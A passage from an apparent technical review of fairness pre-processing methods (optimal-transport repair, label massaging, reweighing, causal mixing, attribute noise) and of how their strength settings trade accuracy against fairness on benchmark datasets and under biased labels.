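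The bound is more useful for choosing where to move the groups. Raising the men's scores to match the women's would also remove the difference, but it would raise the bound from 22 points to 32. The target with the lowest bound, called the Wasserstein barycentre, lies between the groups and weights each by its share of the population. If women were three quarters of the applicants, the barycentre's mean would be 512.5, while the midpoint that Feldman and colleagues use would stay at 475. Two programs set to "full repair" can therefore produce different data.

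del Barrio and colleagues found no satisfactory bound of this kind for partial geometric repair. They also point out that repairing a real sample to λ = 1 may not make the groups identical. Suppose group A has one member with a value of 12, and group B has two members with values of 0 and 6. The barycentre of this sample has half its weight at 4 and half at 8. B's members move to 4 and 8. If A's member must receive a single value, the method assigns the average, 6, and the groups still differ. To make them match, del Barrio and colleagues split A's record into two half-weight copies, one at 4 and one at 8.

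Their calculation covers only the people in the sample, so a lender would have to repeat it for every new applicant. *A Proposal of Smooth Interpolation to Optimal Transport for Restoring Biased Data* (De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo, 2025) extends the full repair smoothly to values outside the sample. A lender can then repair a new application at once if it knows the applicant's group and the population hasn't changed.

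### Changing labels or weights

The strength of massaging is the number of labels that the developer switches. The method works in pairs: one refused member of the disadvantaged group becomes approved, and one approved member of the advantaged group becomes refused. The overall approval rate stays the same. If the groups have n₁ and n₂ members, then after M pairs

remaining gap = original gap − M × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

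Setting the remaining gap to zero gives M = original gap × n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂).

Kamiran and Calders work through an example with ten job applicants. Employers accepted four of the five men and two of the five women, a gap of 40 percentage points. A classifier trained on the original labels ranks the applicants by their estimated chance of acceptance. Massaging then switches the labels of the rejected woman with the highest chance, 40%, and the accepted man with the lowest, 69%. Switching this one pair closes the gap. Switching a second pair would give women a 40-point advantage, and would be much less plausible because the next woman on the list has an estimated chance of only 2%.

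On the Adult data, Kamiran and Calders count 16,192 women and 32,650 men, with a gap of 19.45 percentage points between their rates of positive labels. Removing the whole gap by massaging means swapping the labels of about 2,105 pairs, which changes 8.6% of all labels. Swapping the first half of these pairs removes half the gap and changes the labels that the ranking classifier was least confident about. The second half reduces the gap by the same amount, but it contradicts the other information in the records more, because the classifier was more confident about those labels.

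Kamiran and Calders always made the full correction and described their methods as parameter-free, but a developer can stop after any number of pairs. Other methods choose the labels differently. *GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025), for example, combines a model's confidence in each label with the similarity between records and an explicit incentive for parity.

Reweighing gives each combination of group and outcome a weight:

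w = (share of people in the group × share of people with the outcome) / share of people with both.

Among the ten applicants, half are women, 60% were accepted, and 20% are women who were accepted. An accepted woman therefore gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.6/0.2 = 1.5. The other weights are 0.67 for a rejected woman, 0.75 for an accepted man and 2 for a rejected man. With these weights, the acceptance rate is 60% for both women and men.

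A developer who wants a weaker correction can move each weight part of the way from 1 to its full value:

w(λ) = 1 − λ + λw.

The total weight of each group stays the same, so the gap in the weighted data is 1 − λ times the original. At λ = 0.5, the acceptance rates are 50% for women and 70% for men, which leaves 20 points of the original 40-point gap. Another reweighing formula raises each full weight to the power λ. It also runs from no correction to full correction, but at λ = 0.5 it leaves a gap of 21 points.

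For learning algorithms that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders copy some records and drop others until the four combinations of group and outcome have the right proportions. In their example with 40 people, one group starts with 8 approvals and 12 refusals, and the other with 12 approvals and 8 refusals. Afterwards, each group has 10 approvals and 10 refusals. A half-strength version would leave the first group with 9 approvals and 11 refusals, and the second with 11 approvals and 9 refusals.

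All these gaps are in the training data. On Adult, a decision tree trained on fully resampled data still had a gap of 3.3 points in its predictions.

### Distortion limits

A developer can also use an optimiser to select which records to change. In *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017) look for a randomised transformation of the data that controls discrimination, limits the distortion of each record and keeps the dataset useful for prediction. The transformation can change both features and outcomes, but not the protected attribute.

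The designer gives each possible change a distortion score and limits the average score for each kind of record. For example, if moving someone's income by one bracket scores 1 and switching their outcome scores 5, a limit of 0.2 allows a 20% chance of the first change, a 4% chance of the second, or a combination of smaller chances of both. The scores are a judgement about which changes matter, and doubling all of them has the same effect as halving the limit.

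A distortion limit sets the most the data may change, whereas λ sets how far the data moves. If the best transformation already stays below the limit, raising the limit changes nothing. If the discrimination target is too strict for the limit, no transformation can meet both, and the designer has to relax one of them. A sweep from low to high limits can therefore start with settings that produce no dataset and end with settings that all produce the same one.

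Khodadadian and colleagues' distortion limit on prediction errors also has a minimum. Below it, no solution exists, because no transformation of the inputs can make a given classifier arbitrarily accurate.

### Mixing in a fair distribution

Parity isn't always the aim at full strength. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, let the designer name columns that may legitimately affect a decision even if they differ between groups. Their method estimates how the data would look if the protected attribute influenced outcomes only through permitted columns, and draws a new dataset from that distribution. A variant called CausalPre+ mixes this fair distribution with the original one:

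mixed distribution = α × fair distribution + (1 − α) × original distribution.

One example is hiring for manual labour, where an employer may consider physical strength but not sex. Suppose equal numbers of men and women applied, and 60% of the men and 20% of the women were strong. The employer hired 80% of the strong men, 40% of the strong women and nobody else. That is 70% of all strong applicants, so the fair distribution uses a 70% hiring rate for both strong men and strong women. At α = 0.5, the hiring rates among strong applicants are 75% for men and 55% for women. At α = 0.9, they are 71% and 67%.

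The gap among equally strong applicants shrinks linearly and disappears at α = 1. The overall parity gap falls only from 40 points (48% of men and 8% of women selected) to 28 (42% and 14%), because more of the men are strong. At α = 1, the selection ratio is only 0.33, whereas full geometric repair of the strength column would aim for 1. The two methods therefore differ in their endpoints as well as in how they reach them.

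The straight-line relationship holds for the data but may not hold for a model trained on it. Zheng and colleagues report that on Adult and on a larger census dataset, some discrimination can remain even at α = 0.99.

### Adding noise to the protected attribute

Other methods randomise the record of which group each person belongs to and leave features and outcomes unchanged. These methods come from privacy research. Unlike with λ, a smaller value of their parameter, ε (epsilon), means more change. Under the standard of local differential privacy, no recorded value may be more than e^ε times as likely for a member of one group as for a member of another.

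The simplest method is randomised response. With two groups, it keeps the true value with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

and otherwise records the other group. At ε = 0 the record is a coin toss, at ε = 1 it is right 73% of the time, and at ε = 3 it is right 95% of the time. With k groups, the denominator becomes e^ε + k − 1.

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025) prove in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* that this noise never increases the gap in outcomes between the recorded groups. For two groups of equal size, the gap shrinks to (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) times its original size. A 40-point gap becomes 18 points at ε = 1 and 36 at ε = 3. Most of the effect occurs at low values of ε, and no finite ε leaves the data completely unchanged.

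They also derive the method that minimises the gap for a given level of privacy. It replaces the value for every member of the larger group with a coin toss, and keeps the value for members of the smaller group with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2. The larger group's values stay random even when ε is very large. On Adult, where about a third of the people are women, half of the men would then be recorded as women, and the recorded gap would fall from 19.45 points to about 9.7. Randomised response at the same ε would barely change the data.

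The noise makes the recorded groups look more alike without changing how the real groups differ. It can help by making the group column less predictive of past decisions, and Ghoukasian and Asoodeh measured smaller gaps between the true groups in their experiments. But even the strongest noise, at ε = 0, only makes the column useless to a model, which is equivalent to deleting it. The lender's model could still infer group from district.

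## Experiments that vary the strength on benchmark data

A sweep measures a trained model's accuracy and fairness at each setting of λ or ε, which calculations can only predict. Most researchers alter the training records, train a new model at every setting and test it on unaltered records of other people. Some alter the test records as well. Others keep one trained model and alter only the records it scores, as a lender would if it repaired new applications but kept its old model. These designs can produce different accuracy-fairness curves for the same method and dataset.

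### A small loss on Adult, a total loss on German credit

In 2014, Feldman and colleagues tested different strengths of repair on three datasets. They made 21 versions of each: the original, ten with geometric repair and ten with combinatorial repair, with strength increasing in steps of 0.1. The protected attribute was sex in the Adult dataset and age in German credit, split at 25, where Kamiran and Calders had found the most discrimination. The third dataset, Ricci, contains the exam results of 118 firefighters seeking promotion and comes from a discrimination case that reached the US Supreme Court.

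Full repair lowered the balanced accuracy of a linear support vector machine from about 74% to 72% on Adult, but from about 72% to 50% on German credit. This classifier separates two classes with a weighted sum of the columns, and balanced accuracy is one minus the balanced error rate.

Sampling error can't explain this contrast. The standard error of balanced accuracy is just under 3 points on the German credit test set, which has about 333 people, and about 0.4 points on Adult's 16,281 test records. The German credit model's balanced accuracy was 50%, which is no better than random guessing.

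Feldman and colleagues suspect that the decisions recorded in the dataset caused the loss of accuracy, because other fairness methods lost accuracy on it too. The repair procedure may have added to the loss, because it can merge many different values when one group is small. All three datasets started with a selection ratio below 0.8 and reached 0.8 at some setting. On German credit, the decline in accuracy became uneven beyond that point.

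The Ricci data had no outcome labels, so Feldman and colleagues treated passing everyone with a combined score of at least 70% as the correct decision. They then applied the same rule to the repaired scores. The rule is always right before repair by definition, so every decision that repair changes counts as a mistake, as with the perfect predictor. They warn that the exam may not measure who deserves promotion.

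Geometric and combinatorial repair gave similar results throughout, though they move values differently. Repairing Adult for sex and race together lowered balanced accuracy about as much as the more damaging of the two single repairs. Feldman and colleagues think the size of the dataset helped, since each subgroup remained large. However, their fairness figure for this test averages the ratios of three groups (white women, non-white men and non-white women) against white men, which can hide a low ratio. For example, ratios of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.6 average to 0.9.

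The choice and set-up of the model also mattered. Even before repair, their logistic regression was much fairer and more accurate than another team's on the same data, possibly because theirs gave the two outcome classes equal weight. On Adult, naive Bayes was more accurate than logistic regression at high levels of fairness. Its selection ratio also kept improving after it could guess people's sex from the repaired columns no better than chance. A sweep that measured only how well a model can guess the group would not have shown this improvement.

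### One dataset, two models and two settings

del Barrio and colleagues published a sweep on Adult in 2018 that left the models alone. They trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the columns into a probability, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Both used five numerical columns: age, education level, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours. They then repaired only the 2,500 test records and looked for the λ at which the selection ratio met their criterion of 0.8. For random repair, they averaged 100 runs.

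| Model and repair | Error without repair | λ needed | Error at that λ | Extra mistakes among 2,500 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, random | 20.64% | 0.3 | 20.68% | 1 |
| Logistic regression, geometric | 20.64% | 0.55 | 21.36% | 18 |
| Random forest, random | 16.8% | 0.5 | 19.27% | 62 |
| Random forest, geometric | 16.8% | 0.5 | 20.76% | 99 |

Both models started from nearly the same selection ratio, 0.50 for the logistic regression and 0.48 for the forest. At a given λ, random repair also repairs the same share of records for both models. The required settings can still differ, because the models may select repaired records at different rates.

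Suppose two models each select 20% of men and 10% of women, but the first selects 20% of fully repaired records and the second selects 10%. With the first model, random repair at λ = 0.5 raises the women's rate to 15% and leaves the men's at 20%, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75. With the second, the women's rate stays at 10% and the men's falls to 15%, so the ratio is 0.67. The model that selects fewer repaired records needs a higher λ to reach the same ratio.

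The two models also respond differently to geometric repair. A logistic regression's score is a weighted sum, so a record halfway between two others gets a score halfway between theirs. A tree's vote changes only when a value crosses one of its splits. If a tree splits at 45 hours a week, moving a man from 50 hours to 46 doesn't change its vote, but moving him to 44 may reverse it. del Barrio and colleagues use this non-linearity to explain why the two kinds of repair had more similar effects on the forest's selection ratio than on the logistic regression's.

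The forest also had more accuracy to lose. Its error was 3.8 points lower than the logistic regression's without repair, but only 0.3 points lower (20.45% against 20.77%) after the version of full repair that splits records into weighted copies. The forest's splits were fitted to the original records, so a forest trained on repaired data might have kept more of its lead. The logistic regression had little accuracy to lose, because predicting a low income for everyone on Adult is wrong only about a quarter of the time.

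The origin of the 0.3 setting matters to anyone who reuses it. With a fixed model, random repair at λ = 0.3 should leave 70% of the parity gap. For example, if a model selects 20% of men, 10% of women and 17% of fully repaired records, the rates become 19% for men and 12% for women, a ratio of only 0.63. Two details may explain why del Barrio and colleagues met their criterion at such a low λ.

The criterion may refer to a 95% confidence interval. The paper uses the upper end of the interval when it assigns a level to the unrepaired models. If it did the same here, the measured ratio was below 0.8.

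The other is that repair splits a record into two copies on average. If each copy counted as a whole record in the test, repaired copies would make up two thirds of the test set at λ = 0.5. The forest's error would then be one third of 16.8% plus two thirds of 20.45%, or 19.2%, which is close to the reported 19.27%. If repaired copies made up only half of the test set, the error would be 18.6%. The effective strength was therefore probably higher than the stated λ.

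### Switching labels in images and tables

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tested a cruder correction on neural networks in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*. They switched labels at random in the group for which a model was more accurate, aiming for equal accuracy for men and women rather than equal selection rates.

Cherepanova and colleagues trained face-recognition networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The training set had about 185,000 pictures of 9,177 people, and the test set had pictures of 1,000 other people. The researchers relabelled 10%, 30% or 50% of the men's training pictures with the names of other men. The table shows the results they report, with some entries calculated by subtraction.

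| Men's labels switched | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 88.6% | 4.6 points |
| 30% | 92.4% | 89.4% | 3.0 points |
| 50% | 90.0% | 88.7% | 1.3 points |

At 30%, about half of the reduction in the gap came from better results for women, but at 50%, almost all of it came from worse results for men. A chart showing only the gap would make the stronger setting look better, even though women gained almost nothing from it. In another test, on faces from four racial groups, training a network with switched labels raised accuracy for Asian faces, the group with the worst results, from 90.2% to 91.7%.

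The method failed on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays in which the networks looked for five conditions. Cherepanova and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. With no labels switched, the average AUC was 0.816 for men and 0.781 for women. Switching 1% of women's labels lowered it to 0.700 for men and 0.725 for women, which put women ahead. Switching 5% gave 0.745 for men and 0.697 for women, a wider gap in men's favor than without switching.

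AUC was always lower with label switching than without it. Oddly, changing 1% of women's labels hurt men more than changing 5%. The test set had only 234 images, so chance probably explains some of this pattern.

Random switching ignores what each record contains, whereas *iFlipper* (Zhang, Tae and colleagues, 2023) chooses which labels to switch by comparing similar people. It aims for individual fairness, under which similar people should get similar outcomes. A violation occurs when two similar people in the training data have different labels, and violations between more similar people count more. The strength setting is a cap on the total violations, which the method tries to meet by switching as few labels as possible. A lower cap means a stronger correction.

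Zhang and colleagues tested 10 or 11 caps on each of Adult, COMPAS and German credit, and averaged five runs. As the cap fell, models treated similar people in the test data more consistently, in some cases almost perfectly, and accuracy declined steadily. Three older methods, which rebuild the features instead of the labels, gave scattered results in which different settings overlapped. Those methods balance several goals through several parameters, whereas the cap directly limits one quantity in the training data. They did not measure parity in this sweep, and a model that treats similar people alike can still select one group far more often if the groups' features differ.

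### Sweeps from 2025 and 2026

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh measured the effect of adding noise to the protected attribute in Adult and in the Law School Admission Council (LSAC) records of law students. On the LSAC data, the model predicts who will pass the bar exam. Their Adult task uses an income threshold of $26,000 instead of the usual $50,000, so its accuracy figures are not comparable with those of most other studies. They trained gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, on the noisy data at several values of ε. They tested the models on unaltered records and averaged the results over 20 runs.

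Their gap-minimising noise left accuracy close to that of a model trained on the original data at every ε they tried. On LSAC, the parity gap and the gap in true positive rates nearly halved. On Adult, fairness improved by at least 2%. Accuracy probably changed little because the noise affects only the group column, and the other columns contain most of the information the trees use for prediction.

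The gains were larger at high values of ε, where randomised response changes little but the gap-minimising method still randomises the larger group's values. The gap-minimising method therefore alters the data at every ε in a sweep, so researchers have to add the result for unaltered data separately as a baseline.

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh then divided people into five racial groups, five levels of family income, or ten combinations of race and sex. The gaps were larger with more groups, but the noise still reduced them without much effect on accuracy. When they trained logistic regressions and corrected the predictions afterwards, however, their noise gave higher accuracy than randomised response on Adult at low ε, but also a larger equalised odds gap.

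Zheng and colleagues varied α, the share of the fair distribution in CausalPre+, on the COMPAS dataset. They divided the records into five parts, used each part once as the test set, and altered only the training data. Their measure of discrimination compares the odds of a positive prediction between groups, among people with the same values in the permitted columns. It runs from 0 (no discrimination) to 1.

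They chose α = 0.83 for logistic regression and α = 0.95 for both a random forest and a neural network. Lower values of α gave higher AUC and more discrimination, although individual results scattered around the trend. The forest had a higher setting than the logistic regression, as in the experiment by del Barrio and colleagues with random repair. The values are not comparable between the two experiments, because α = 0.83 and λ = 0.3 control different changes and the researchers used different criteria.

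Changing α had less effect on Adult and on Census-KDD (the larger census dataset, with 196,130 records), where even α = 0.99 could leave some discrimination. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a stronger link between the protected attributes and the labels.

At full strength, their method reduced discrimination on Census-KDD by 77% for logistic regression, 69% for the forest and 59% for the neural network. AUC fell by less than 0.7% in every case. They think the more flexible models pick up finer correlations, including misleading ones, which would explain why discrimination fell less for those models.

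CausalPre also has settings that unintentionally act as a second strength parameter. To estimate the fair distribution, it divides the columns into overlapping sets and analyzes each set separately. When Zheng and colleagues limited the sets to fewer than nine columns on Adult, AUC fell by 2.6% and discrimination also fell. Smaller sets lose some of the relationships between columns, both useful and discriminatory. A developer who changes the set size along with α can't tell which change affected the results.

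### Overshoot

In the 2014 sweep, some partial repairs gave selection ratios above 1, which Feldman and colleagues describe as unfair to the majority group. A higher λ is therefore not always fairer, even for a method that aims for equality at λ = 1.

Experiments by del Barrio and colleagues show that overshoot can depend on the model. They compared three versions of full repair: one that repairs all five columns together and gives each record a single new set of values, one that repairs each column separately, and one that splits records into weighted copies.

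| Full repair of the test data | Ratio, logistic regression | Ratio, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Single new value for each record | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Each column separately | 0.94 | 1.09 |
| Records split into weighted copies | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the same repaired records, the logistic regression still favoured men slightly, while the forest favoured women. The first two versions leave some differences between the groups, and a model's rules can make these differences favour either group. Splitting the records removed the differences, and both models reached parity.

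The forest's overshoot could also be due to chance, since both of its 95% confidence intervals (0.98 to 1.22 and 0.98 to 1.20) include 1. Even if the true ratio were 1.10, men's selection rate would be 91% of women's, well above four-fifths.

### Conditions that go with each shape

The curves from these experiments fall into several shapes. The last column of the table gives a likely reason for each.

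| As strength rises | Where it happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy hardly changes | Logistic regression on Adult with random repair; noisy group column on Adult and LSAC | The model gets little accuracy from the information that changes |
| Accuracy declines steadily | *iFlipper* on three datasets; CausalPre+ on COMPAS | Each step changes more of the labels or relationships that the model learns from |
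| Accuracy is flat, then falls steeply | Switched labels on CelebA | Plenty of training pictures make up for a moderate share of wrong labels |
| Accuracy falls steeply, then levels off | Random forest on Adult with geometric repair | A flexible model meets records unlike its training data |
| Results move back and forth | Switched labels on CheXpert | The test set is small and training is partly random |
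| Fairness hardly improves before full strength | CausalPre+ on Adult and Census-KDD | The labels depend strongly on the protected attribute |

If the argument about borderline applicants is right, accuracy should stay nearly flat at first and then fall steeply. Averaged over men and women, accuracy on CelebA was about 90.9% both with no labels switched and with 30% of men's labels switched, but it fell to 89.4% when half of men's labels were switched. This fits the argument, although Cherepanova and colleagues switched labels at random, not just in borderline cases. The network had about 20 pictures per person, so the correct labels could probably outweigh a minority of wrong ones.

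The forest's curve has nearly the opposite shape. Geometric repair at λ = 0.5 raised the forest's error by 4.0 points, and full repair raised it by 3.7 to 5.9 points, depending on the version. At least two thirds of the loss therefore came in the first half of the scale. The theoretical curves assume the best possible decisions at each strength, whereas this forest still used rules learned from unrepaired data.

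The German credit result doesn't fit neatly into the table. Accuracy on that dataset fell to chance, while the same repair on Adult lowered balanced accuracy by only 2 points. The datasets differ in size, protected attribute and task, and any of these differences could have contributed. Each explanation in the table rests on one or two experiments that changed several conditions at once. Feldman and colleagues called for a systematic study of how dataset features and learning algorithms affect repair. Such a study would have to vary one condition at a time.

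### Chance, design and labels

A single run at each setting can produce a convincing curve by chance. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) compares many models trained on different small samples of the same data and tested on the full population. For many datasets and types of model, the gap in selection rates varied much more than accuracy did. Retraining alone can therefore produce a model that is fairer and about as accurate. Small training samples probably exaggerate this variation, but it also affects a sweep that trains one model per setting. If the gap falls from 12 points at λ = 0.4 to 9 at λ = 0.5, a developer needs repeated runs at both settings to know whether the repair caused the drop.

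Repetition is also useful on artificial data. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) describes a sweep of geometric and random repair over five equally spaced values of λ, run on ten independently generated datasets, each with 4,500 training and 760 test records. Five values are enough to show a broad trend but can miss a sharp change near the end of the scale, where geometric repair of the invented test scores had its largest effect on the selection ratio.

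Following the original papers, that sweep also applies geometric repair to both the training and test data, but random repair only to the test data. Any difference between the two curves could therefore come from the repair method or from the choice of data to repair. Separating these causes would require running both repairs under both designs.

A curve of accuracy against fairness may also come from varying something other than the strength of pre-processing. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) plots such curves for models trained on synthetic data with privacy protection. Reweighing reduced disparities with a limited loss of accuracy, but the points along each curve come from different levels of privacy protection, while the strength of reweighing stays the same, so a developer can't use the curves to decide how strongly to reweigh.

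If the test labels are biased, a measured loss of accuracy may only mean that the model reproduces less of the past prejudice, and more runs or finer steps in strength do not solve this problem. Changing the test labels can reverse the result. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) reports the usual trade-off on real-world test data and the opposite pattern on corrected test data.

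## Simulations and administrative data in which the cost shrinks or disappears

When the test labels come from prejudiced officials, a correct decision that contradicts theirs counts as a mistake. Suppose groups A and B each have 200 applicants, 100 of them qualified. A's records are accurate, but officials recorded 20 of B's qualified applicants as unqualified. One model is trained on these records and another on corrected data. Both approve 90 of A's qualified applicants and 10 of its unqualified ones, but their decisions for B differ.

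| Applicants in B | Number | Uncorrected model approves | Corrected model approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, recorded as qualified | 80 | 70 | 72 |
| Qualified, recorded as unqualified | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Unqualified | 100 | 8 | 10 |

The next table scores both models on all 400 people, first against the recorded labels and then against the true ones.

| | Uncorrected model | Corrected model |
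|---|---|---|
| Selection ratio | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy, recorded labels | 90% | 86% |
| Accuracy, true labels | 86% | 90% |
| True positive gap, recorded labels | 2.5 points | 0 |
| True positive gap, true labels | 18 points | 0 |
| False positive gap, recorded labels | 1.7 points | 13.3 points |
| False positive gap, true labels | 2 points | 0 |

The correction lowers accuracy by four points when measured against the records but raises it by four points when measured against applicants' true qualifications. The corrected model approves 16 more of the qualified applicants who are mislabelled as unqualified, and these correct approvals are scored as errors when checked against the records. Its other changes cancel out because it approves two more of the correctly recorded qualified applicants and two more of the unqualified ones.

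The recorded labels also distort the equalised odds gap. They hide most of the uncorrected model's unfairness, because officials had already recorded most of the qualified people it refuses as unqualified. They also make the corrected model look biased towards B, because 18 of its good decisions in that group count as false positives.

### Adding bias to known labels

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) criticize researchers for acknowledging biased labels when they design fair models but ignoring them when they evaluate those models. To test how much this matters, they simulated data with both biased and unbiased labels. Some datasets were fully synthetic, with true outcomes that did not depend on the protected attribute. For others, they treated recorded reoffending in the COMPAS data as the true outcome and added biased labels. Because reoffending rates in COMPAS differ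 between groups, they also made a version of the test data with records removed to equalize the rates.

They compared ordinary training with reweighing, an in-processing penalty on unequal selection, and a new method that applies a similar penalty to unlabelled records. They repeated each experiment ten times and measured accuracy with a weighted F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives the model finds.

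Wick and colleagues trained a series of models on the equalised COMPAS data, with the bias setting at 0.25, varying only how strongly the training objective enforced parity. Fairer models were less accurate against the biased labels but more accurate against the original ones. The fair methods' advantage on the original labels grew as the researchers added more label bias.

When the real difference in reoffending rates was kept, however, enforcing parity lowered accuracy when little label bias was added, even against the original labels. It helped only once the added label bias was large enough, possibly because the bias then outweighed the other differences between the groups.

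A second experiment held label bias at 20% and added selection bias, which arises when the training sample doesn't represent the population. Wick and colleagues made positive examples from the protected group increasingly rare in the training data, but not in the test data. Reweighing and the in-processing penalty both corrected for the gap in the training sample, which was larger than the gap in the population, so they ended up favouring the protected group. Accuracy fell against both sets of labels. It fell because the correction was too strong for the population, but a developer who saw this curve might conclude that fairness itself reduces accuracy.

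The penalty on unlabelled records kept the selection ratio close to 1, but it benefited from unlabelled data without selection bias. A reviewer on the NeurIPS page for *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) called this a critical limitation and also objected to the reliance on synthetic data. The conference accepted the paper because the reviewers found its ideas unusually interesting, though they thought the experimental validation was lacking.

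In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) re-examine these experiments and judge reweighing differently, concluding that it corrects selection bias but not label bias. For example, if half of B's positive records are missing at random, this selection bias halves every B applicant's odds of a positive label. Giving each remaining positive record a weight of 2 restores the odds exactly.

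Wrong labels have a less uniform effect. If officials wrongly label 20% of B's qualified applicants as unqualified, someone with a 90% chance of being qualified has a 72% chance of a positive label, which divides the odds by 3.5. Someone with a 50% chance of being qualified has a 40% chance of a positive label, which divides the odds by only 1.5, so no single weight can correct both. Part of the disagreement with Wick and colleagues may also come from their experimental design, because their test of selection bias always included some label bias.

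### When a fairness rule recovers the best decisions

A lender that cares only about accuracy might still want a fairness rule if its data are biased. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, work out when such a rule leads to the most accurate classifier. They assume that the best classifier approves the same share of both groups and has the same error rates in both. They also assume that the data for group A are sound, while in group B some records are missing, some qualified people have negative labels, or both.

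Ordinary training can go badly wrong when records are missing. Suppose the best classifier would approve 90 applicants in B, of whom 60 are qualified and 30 are not. If two thirds of the qualified ones are missing from the data, 20 qualified and 30 unqualified applicants remain. Refusing them all produces 20 recorded errors and approving them all produces 30, so the trained model refuses everyone in B.

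Equal opportunity, the requirement that both groups have the same true positive rate, can prevent this. Under that rule, the model can refuse everyone in B only if it also refuses everyone in A, which would produce many errors on A's sound data. The bias doesn't distort B's measured true positive rate, because the missing or mislabelled people are a random selection of B's qualified applicants. In the invented example, the corrected model approves 90% of B's qualified applicants under either set of labels.

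When the only problem is missing positive records, the rule recovers the best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r((1 − e)β − e) > 0,

where r is B's share of the population, e is the best classifier's error rate, and β is the share of B's positive records that remain. For r, e and β all equal to 1/3, as when B is a third of the population in the example with 90 applicants, the left side is about 0.19, so the rule works. When both kinds of bias are present, a simpler condition is enough: if B makes up at most a third of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a quarter of the time, equal opportunity works however severe the bias, as long as some positive and negative records remain.

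Blum and Stangl compare this rule with two alternatives. Their version of reweighting gives B's positive records more weight until the two groups have the same positive rate.

| Correction | Positive records missing | Positive labels wrong | Both kinds of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Works under the stated conditions | Works under similar conditions | Works under similar conditions |
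| Equalised odds | Works under the same conditions | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Works | Works | Fails |

When labels are wrong, equalised odds fails because the best classifier appears to violate it, as the corrected model does with its 13-point false positive gap. Reweighting still works in this model. It can't restore every probability, but it only has to put the right applicants above the cut-off. In the invented example, it would give each positive record in B a weight of 1.5, so that the 80 positive records balance the 120 negative ones.

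Two biases can also cancel out in the recorded positive rate. Suppose B has 100 qualified and 300 unqualified applicants, the same proportions as A. Two thirds of the unqualified applicants are missing from the data, and officials mislabelled half of the qualified ones. That leaves 50 positives and 150 negatives. B's recorded positive rate is still 25%, so reweighting changes nothing. But half of the qualified applicants have negative labels, so the training data favour neither approving nor refusing them. Equal recorded rates therefore don't prove that the labels are correct.

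Blum and Stangl also reject parity as a way to recover the best classifier. In their counterexample, half of each group is qualified, but half of B's qualified applicants are missing from the data. The best classifier then approves half of A's records but only a third of B's, so a parity rule would exclude it. This argument depends on missing records, because if the data had only wrong labels, the best classifier would still approve equal shares of both groups.

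All these results assume unlimited data, equal true rates of qualification across groups, and bias that affects qualified people in B at random. The proof doesn't apply if officials mislabel mainly borderline applicants or those from one district. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution, provided the most accurate classifier is already fair and is robust in a sense the paper defines, and the amount of bias meets certain conditions.

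### Noisier information about one group

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) argue in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* that historic differences in opportunity can make the features describe one group less well, even when the labels are correct. They assume correct labels and equal rates of qualification, and examine how much accuracy a classifier loses by satisfying equal opportunity when qualified and unqualified people are harder to tell apart in one group.

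One example uses exam scores with a standard deviation of 1. In the privileged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people average 4. In the other group, the averages are 1 and 4. Half of each group is qualified. The best cut-offs are 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the other, with error rates of 2.3% and 6.7%.

At these cut-offs, 2.3% of qualified people in the privileged group fail, compared with 6.7% in the other group. Lowering the other group's cut-off to 2 reduces the failure rate among its qualified members to 2.3%, but 15.9% of its unqualified members then pass, and the group's overall error rises to 9.1%. Raising the privileged group's cut-off to 2.5 instead increases that group's error from 2.3% to 3.7%. Either way, equal opportunity lowers accuracy on these data.

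Dutta and colleagues prove that another population always exists in which the same fair classifier is also the most accurate one. In this example, the second group's unqualified members average 0 in that ideal population instead of 1. A cut-off of 2 is then best for both groups, with an error of 2.3%. On the observed scores, the same cut-off has an error of 9.1% for the second group.

Because such a population always exists, its existence isn't evidence that the observed data are biased. That claim needs a separate argument that the ideal scores describe people better than the recorded scores do. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, add that Dutta and colleagues' measure of separability doesn't translate easily into guarantees about standard fairness measures. Sharma and colleagues use a stricter definition of ideal data, which requires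 the best classifier to be exactly fair however the two kinds of error are weighted. If a single score follows a bell curve in each subgroup, data can meet this definition for equal opportunity only if both groups have the same proportion of qualified people.

Better information reduces the accuracy lost to fairness, even without assuming an ideal population. Dutta and colleagues add a second test for the disadvantaged group, with average scores of 1 for unqualified people and 2 for qualified people. This lowers the group's lowest possible error from 6.7% to 5.7%, and its error under the equal opportunity rule from 9.1% to 7.3%. They prove that a new feature helps in this way exactly when it provides information about the outcome that the existing features don't.

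### Approximating a world without discrimination

In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann test whether two pre-processing methods can approximate data from a hypothetical world in which the protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features. Both methods adjust values by rank, like the repair by Feldman and colleagues. However, they give members of the protected group the other group's values instead of a midpoint, and they rank each person only among similar members of their own group. They adjust the outcome as well as each feature that the protected attribute affects. The two methods differ in how they estimate the ranks.

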